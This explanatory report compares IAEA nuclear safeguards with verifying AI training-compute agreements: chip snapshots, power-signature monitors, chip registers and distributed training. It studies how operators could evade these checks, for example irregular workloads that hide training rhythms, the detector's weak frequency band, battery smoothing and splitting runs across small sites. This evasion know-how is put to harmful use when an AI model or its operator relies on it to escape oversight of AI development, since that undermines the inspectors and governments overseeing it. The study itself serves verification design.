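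Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more chips. Running for longer on fewer chips hardly helps the operator, since the inspector then has more monitoring periods in which to sample one of those chips. Shavit finds that this strategy raises the chance of evasion by less than 5%. The estimate assumes that training uses every chip at full speed. Real runs are less efficient, so they need more chips and are easier to catch.

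However, the guarantee covers only runs that continue to at least 2*H* operations. A snapshot from the first *H* operations does not prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. To catch a run before it exceeds the limit, the inspector has to set *H* to half the limit or less, which at least doubles the number of inspections.

### Inspectors needed, then and now

Several operators might each contribute a few chips to one forbidden run, so Shavit also considers monitoring all the chips in the world as a single stock. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10²⁵ operations. Catching it with 90% probability would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

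These chip counts are dated. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, and developers have since bought large numbers of faster ones. There is no official count, so any update has to start from an assumption. If the world's AI chips now have as much computing power as 50 million H100s, they could perform about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations a year. Detecting a run of 10²⁵ operations would then take about 382,000 inspections a year. That would require 382 inspectors, more than the IAEA had in 2021.

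The largest runs have also grown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that their computing use doubles about every six months. At that rate, nine doublings from PaLM in early 2022 give about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations by late 2026. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, the same 50 million H100s would need only about 3,800 inspections a year, enough work for four inspectors. The workload therefore depends mainly on whether the agreement covers only the very largest runs or keeps a fixed threshold while the world's computing capacity grows.

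The assumption that an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year also deserves caution. The inspector would have to check four or five chips a day, searching each for tampering by an expert adversary. If each chip took a whole working day, an inspector could check about 220 a year, and the threshold of 10²⁵ would require more than 1,700 inspectors.

Snapshots could do much more than a power meter to limit undeclared work on declared chips. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips over 100 days, even the most favourable power analysis could not exclude undeclared work equal to 5.9% of capacity. If the operator used 590 chips only for that work, a random sample of 38 chips would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. At one snapshot every ten days, almost every chip would have logged at least one snapshot by the end of the 100 days. If the operator instead spread the work evenly over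 all the chips, the 38 sampled chips would hold about 380 snapshots, about 22 of which would show undeclared work.

### The hardware that is still missing

These calculations assume that the chips log their weights accurately. Each chip must run only approved firmware, let an outsider verify which version it is running, and block any return to an older version that lacks logging. The firmware must also interrupt the chip, read its memory, hash the contents and sign the result. Shavit notes that some chips may already have several of these features, but many of the hundreds of thousands sold by 2023 lack them and may be impossible to upgrade.

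Other parts of the design are unsolved. Training programs store weights in different areas of memory, so the firmware needs a reliable way to find them. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell such work from training. Until there is one, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the inspector could vouch only for the rest.

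An operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic protections. Shavit therefore relies on physical inspection to find the damage that most such attacks leave, ideally with packaging that shows any attempt to open it. Ansari likewise argues for hardware that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do, rather than hardware that makes it impossible.

Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms and places on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. NVIDIA's H100s already count their operations and memory accesses, but those counters were designed for debugging and offer weak protection against an operator who wants to falsify them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and that these would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread.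 If companies started at the end of 2026, inspectors could rely on such chips from mid-2032 at the earliest. They would still need some other way to find unregistered chips.

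## Facilities and chips that were never declared

Every detection probability calculated so far assumes that the violation is among the items the inspector samples from. If a state makes plutonium in a secret plant, an inspector who measures every can in its declared store will not detect it. If the violator chooses to use declared material with probability *q*, a sample with a 90% detection probability reveals the violation with probability 0.9*q*.

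The IAEA aims for about a 90% chance of detecting significant diversions. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, ties this standard to diversions of the most sensitive material from declared facilities, and adds that overall detection probabilities are hard to quantify because espionage sometimes plays a large role. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) takes the target to imply that inspectors would miss about 10% of undeclared enrichment, but the target doesn't support that figure because it applies only to declared facilities.

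### Why more sampling stops helping

Suppose a state can take plutonium from a declared store, produce it secretly in a declared reactor, or build a secret reactor, and that its chances of being caught are 90%, 50% and 20%. If it cares only about avoiding detection, it builds the secret reactor. Raising the chance of detection at the store to 99% would take many more measurements and leave the state's risk at 20%. Inspectors would do better to halve the sample at the store and use the savings to look for secret reactors. If the sample was a small share of the stock, halving it would lower the chance of detection there to about 68%, still well above the other two.

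Inspectors still need to do some sampling of the declared plutonium store. If they stopped, the state could take plutonium from it, which is much quicker and cheaper than building a reactor. Sampling declared material forces a state that wants to cheat to use slower and more expensive routes, but beyond a certain point, more sampling adds nothing.

Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They estimate a verification system's chance of catching a violation as roughly its chance on the route where detection is least likely. They acknowledge that this ignores the cost of each route and the possibility that an operator splits a violation between routes, for example by doing half of a forbidden run on declared chips and half on hidden ones. To guard against splitting, they suggest setting the threshold for each type of violation at half the overall limit.

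### What changed after Iraq

Comprehensive safeguards agreements covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, but routine inspectors could access only the accounting records and agreed points in declared facilities. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been pursuing nuclear weapons at secret facilities while the IAEA was inspecting its declared ones. According to Baker, Iraq nearly succeeded, and the failure to detect this led governments to strengthen the system greatly.

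The IAEA's governing board acted first on new plants. Until 1992, a state had to send preliminary design information 180 days before nuclear material entered a plant. Under the new rule, it must do so as soon as it decides to build the plant. In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2 to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme separated measures that inspectors could take under existing agreements from those that required new legal powers from states. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state can choose to accept.

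A state that accepts the Additional Protocol also has to declare uranium mines, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. These declarations give inspectors more chances to notice a contradiction. For instance, if a factory makes more centrifuges than the declared enrichment plants need, inspectors can ask where the others went.

The protocol also grants inspectors complementary access, which lets them visit places outside the routine inspections to check that a declared site holds no undeclared material or to resolve a question about the state's declarations. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site they are already visiting. They may also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy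 the request at nearby locations or by other means. It can also ask for managed access, which lets it shield commercial or sensitive information as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

### Judging the state as a whole

From the early 2000s the IAEA began to plan inspections for each state as a whole instead of facility by facility. Its analysts use acquisition path analysis, the mapping of plausible routes to a bomb, to decide where to concentrate. Consider two routes, with invented probabilities of detection at each step:

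| Route | Detection at each step | Detection overall |
|---|---|---|
| Divert declared spent fuel, reprocess it secretly, make metal secretly | 90%, 30%, 20% | 94% |
| Convert, enrich and make metal from undeclared uranium, all secretly | 30%, 30%, 20% | 61% |

If the steps are independent, raising the 90% to 99% increases the chance of detecting the first route to over 99% but leaves the second at 61%. Raising the 20% to 50% increases both, to 97% and about 76%, so improving detection at steps the routes share is especially valuable. But inspectors can calculate only the 90% from a sampling plan. The other figures depend on how well the IAEA can find places that nobody has told it about.

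Environmental sampling is one of the best tools in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for traces of uranium and plutonium. The laboratories can measure the mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) in a single particle about a thousandth of a millimetre across. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant declared to produce only low-enriched uranium needs an explanation. Because the method is so sensitive, inspectors can contaminate samples themselves. They therefore work in pairs and swipe their own hands and clothing first. They also record a baseline for each location and compare later samples with it.

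Inspectors need to know where to take ordinary swipes, but sampling the air, water or soil over a wide area could in principle reveal a plant whose location is unknown. Under the protocol, the IAEA cannot ask for access to do this until its board has approved the method and the procedures.

Baker concludes that the IAEA learns of suspicious sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and that it has no independent process for finding secret facilities as thorough as its checks on declared ones. The tips matter most where the Additional Protocol is in force, because inspectors can then visit the sites. Other countries give much more weight to an IAEA sample from the site than to an accusation from a rival's intelligence agency, which they tend to discount.

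### What the IAEA concludes when it finds nothing

For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. It can do so only if it has found no sign of a violation under any of its three objectives. It first drew this conclusion in 1999. According to Baker, the IAEA does not report that states without the protocol have no undeclared facilities.

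The broader conclusion is a judgement about the evidence and does not include a probability that a secret plant exists. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 5% chance of one. If the search would find an existing plant half the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 2.6%. If it would find one only a fifth of the time, the chance falls only to 4.0%. Nobody can measure how often such a search succeeds, because that would require a random sample of secret plants.

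Some parts of the search do allow a calculation. If inspectors visit a site at random times, *f* times a year on average, and evidence of a violation lasts *t* years, the chance that at least one visit falls within that time is

1 − *e*^(−*ft*).

With two visits a year, evidence that lasts three months has a 39% chance of still being there during a visit, and evidence that lasts five years has a chance of over 99.9%. Detection also depends on whether the inspector recognises the evidence. This calculation applies only to sites that inspectors already know to visit.

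Nuclear safeguards have an encouraging record against undeclared facilities, but there have been few serious attempts to cheat, and a plant that nobody has found would not appear in the record. Baker finds no known major failures where the Additional Protocol was in force, whereas inspections under comprehensive agreements alone repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though all the weapon programmes behind those facilities were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

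Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can reduce measures at some declared facilities. This makes sense if the state has no secret plant to process diverted material. But the reduced sampling depends on a judgement that nobody can quantify.

### The three objectives applied to AI

| IAEA objective | Counterpart in AI | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Detect diversion of declared material | Detect false records of declared training | Replay |
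| Detect undeclared production at declared facilities | Detect undeclared training on declared chips | Chip snapshots, power monitoring |
| Detect undeclared material or activities in the state | Detect undeclared chips and data centres | Chip registers, satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers, intelligence |

Replay checks whether the declared training record is correct. The other two rows concern whether it is complete, and a violator who expects thorough replay has a strong reason to choose one of them. The last row also includes undeclared chips inside a known data centre, so inspectors would have to check which chips are in the building as well as what the listed ones are doing.

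An undeclared cluster of chips is more ambiguous evidence of wrongdoing than an undeclared nuclear plant. Baker notes that states generally have no peaceful reason to keep a nuclear facility secret. A company might leave thousands of AI chips unlisted because it uses them for weather forecasting or keeps poor records. An agreement can reduce this ambiguity by making registration compulsory, so that failing to register is itself a violation.

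### Undeclared training at a declared site

Total energy use sets only a loose limit on undeclared computation, but the pattern of power use over time can show what kind of work the chips are doing. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Inference for many users lacks this steady rhythm because requests start and finish at different times.

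In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether an inspector could detect this rhythm with a meter on a data centre's power supply. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they used a method from sonar that follows a drifting tone. With a threshold that raised false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, the method detected training in at least 96% of the periods when the operator was training without trying to hide it. They used simulated data because power measurements from whole data centres are proprietary.

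The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced detection almost as much, because it smooths out the rhythm the inspector is looking for. An ordinary electricity meter that reports every few minutes would be useless.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of disguising training. Most made little difference, but making the work very irregular hid many of the five-minute periods. They tested two forms of this disguise by watching 200 runs of each for a day, and combined the evidence from successive periods so that an honest site had only about a 0.1% chance of an alarm:

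| Form of irregular work | Five-minute periods hidden | Runs flagged in 1 hour | Later results | Extra computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker disguise | 55% | 68% | 95% in 3 hours, 100% in 6 hours | 267% |
| Stronger disguise | 73% | 44% | 75% in 6 hours, 87% in 24 hours | 93% |

Longer observation helps less than it would if periods were independent, because every period of a run has the same basic rhythm and some rhythms are much easier to disguise. With independent periods, a method that missed 73% of them would have only a 2% chance of missing all 12 in an hour. For the stronger form, the method was weak between about 0.9 and 1.3 cycles a second, where it flagged only 1–7% of periods. Twenty-six of the 200 runs went undetected for the whole day, and 25 of those would probably never have triggered an alarm. Shared measurement errors limit the value of repeated readings in a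 plutonium store in the same way.

The disguise takes a lot of extra computing, which should deter some operators. But Kimpson and colleagues measured the extra computing on a model with 30 million parameters, and the amount may be different for a large one. Batteries that smooth the power supply could also hide the rhythm, and a data centre may have them for ordinary reasons. The inspector would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. Even a clear signal shows only a regular cycle, which other software or training that the agreement allows can also produce.

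### Comparing a chip with its declared work

An inspector can also record what the declared work looks like and flag anything else, similar to the IAEA's baseline for environmental samples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this by clamping a sensor around a power cable of one NVIDIA H200. The permitted work was idling and two phases of inference, reading prompts and generating text.

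The test day included 188 usable episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, the shortest lasting about five seconds. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, even though it had been given no examples of training. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If the same rate held for 10,000 monitored chips, they would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single alarm, and the test included less than half an hour of text generation.

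Honest work can also look different from one day to the next. A reference that Kimpson built from about four minutes of text generation on a single day flagged 29% of honest text generation from other days. Using recordings from several days largely solved this in the experiment, but a real service runs many models with varying demand, and the inspector would have to record every permitted kind of work.

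Inspectors may notice an incomplete reference because it causes false alarms. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. But if an operator trains a model while the inspector is recording supposedly permitted work, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. Inspectors therefore have to control the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training. The test has to resemble the training an operator might hide, because a corrupted monitor can still catch an obvious example.

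An alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. Kimpson compares it to an IAEA anomaly, which leads to an investigation rather than a finding of guilt. The experiment used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. The results are good evidence that the electrical signal contains enough information, but they give little indication of how many investigations a large data centre would require.

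### Counting chips that nobody declared

Neither kind of sensor helps if inspectors don't know the data centre exists. They can start their search with the factories, because AI chips are hard to make and a few companies supply most of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders. Inspectors could then compare total production with the chips that owners declare.

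*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that analysts can identify which company owns 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. They could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and the missing chips are unlikely to be all in one place.

Still, if each of the million unexplained chips matched an H100 and ran at 40% of its peak speed, together they could perform 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, in about seven hours. Even 10,000 of them could do so in 29 days. In nuclear terms, the unexplained chips are many times the goal amount. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a site with the power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but nobody can rule one out with full confidence.

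A register could track each new chip from the factory, through every sale, to disposal. Chips could also help prove where they are by responding to coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response shows that the chip is near the server. If many chips stopped responding, that would also be a warning sign. But as with snapshots, many chips already in use lack the firmware for this. Registration rules would have to cover these older chips through sales records and inspections until they wear out or become too slow to matter.

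### Looking for buildings and power lines

A large data centre is hard to hide because of its electricity supply. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity in 2023. Satellite images can show large buildings and transmission lines, and inspectors can compare grid records with the list of declared sites. But a state might generate its own power, since some naval reactors produce more than 100 megawatts of electricity. It might also build underground, in which case satellite images might show the excavation but not its purpose.

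This advantage is shrinking. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, computing that takes 130 megawatts today will need about 12 megawatts in five years.

Satellites and grid records also work poorly against small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated an operator that splits training among places with no more computing power than 16 H100s each. That is the limit above which the 2025 treaty proposal would require registration. Newer training methods exchange much less data, so these sites could work together over ordinary internet connections. Rahman allowed up to two years for a run and estimated the cost of the cheapest hardware:

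| Operations to reach | Rule with this threshold | Small sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2025 treaty proposal | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column gives the computing that a well-designed run at one large site would need to produce an equally good model. An operator that spends $3.8 billion to reach 10²⁶ operations would get a model that such a run could produce with about a fifth as many operations. Distributed training is therefore a serious threat to low thresholds but a very inefficient way to compete at the frontier.

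The larger figures are also extrapolations. The largest published run using these methods trained a model with about 73 billion parameters and used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly one two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel, then extended them to as many as 250 times that number. The conclusion that small sites could cross the lower thresholds looks much more reliable than the exact costs given for the highest ones.

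To make this harder, Rahman suggests that registration rules also count the memory attached to the chips, so that sites could hold only smaller models. This would raise the cost of evading the 10²⁵ threshold by about half and require about five times as many sites to reach the same quality. Monitoring internet traffic looks much less promising, because the traffic is encrypted and fits within the capacity of an average American home internet connection.

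### People and surprise inspections

Using more sites means more people know about the operation. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of 20 at one secret data centre would have an 18% chance of exposing it within a year. With three people at each of 34 sites, the chance would be 64%. Rewards and legal protection for people who report could raise the 1%, and neither needs new hardware.

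But people working for a determined government are not independent in this way, because it can choose loyal staff, keep them ignorant of the purpose, and punish anyone who talks. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but poor against states. He rates chip registers with location checks as high against private groups and medium against states. Interviews by inspectors and intelligence work could help detect state programmes, but nobody knows how often they would succeed.

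Sampling can help again if inspectors have a wider list that is certain to include the hidden sites. Suppose electricity records identify 100,000 buildings with enough power, and 34 of them contain parts of an illegal run. By the IAEA's formula, visiting 6,548 buildings at random would give a 90% chance of reaching at least one of the 34. If the whole run were at one large site, the same chance would take 90,000 visits, so splitting a run across sites makes it easier to find. Most countries would not accept thousands of searches of innocent companies, and an operator with its own generator might not be on the list. Still, tips and purchase records could shorten the list, and one discovered site could contain evidence that leads to the rest.

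### Is the AI search easier or harder?

AI inspectors would have an advantage that the IAEA lacks, because only a few factories make advanced chips, whereas uranium occurs naturally in many countries. If states registered chips at those factories, a would-be violator would have to steal or smuggle chips, use ones made before registration began, or build its own factory. Getting enough chips for a large secret training run may be harder than hiding the building.

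However, computation leaves no equivalent of uranium particles. If an operator removes the chips and erases the records, swipe samples from the empty data centre will not show what model the operator trained there. Inspectors would have to find the chips, the model, surviving records or a witness. Because physical evidence is short-lived, early detection matters more, and the kind of later investigation that environmental sampling allows is less effective.

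Better methods also keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability. Rahman cites an estimate that the computing needed for pretraining falls by a factor of three each year. Combined with a 1.6-fold yearly gain in work per watt, this cuts the power needed by a factor of 4.8 each year. At these rates, a capability that once needed a 130-megawatt site would need about 1.2 megawatts after three years.

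For this reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They think its role is to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will later spread. States that wanted more time could restrict chip production or research on more efficient training. Both would be costly, and inspectors would then also have to look for undeclared factories and experiments.
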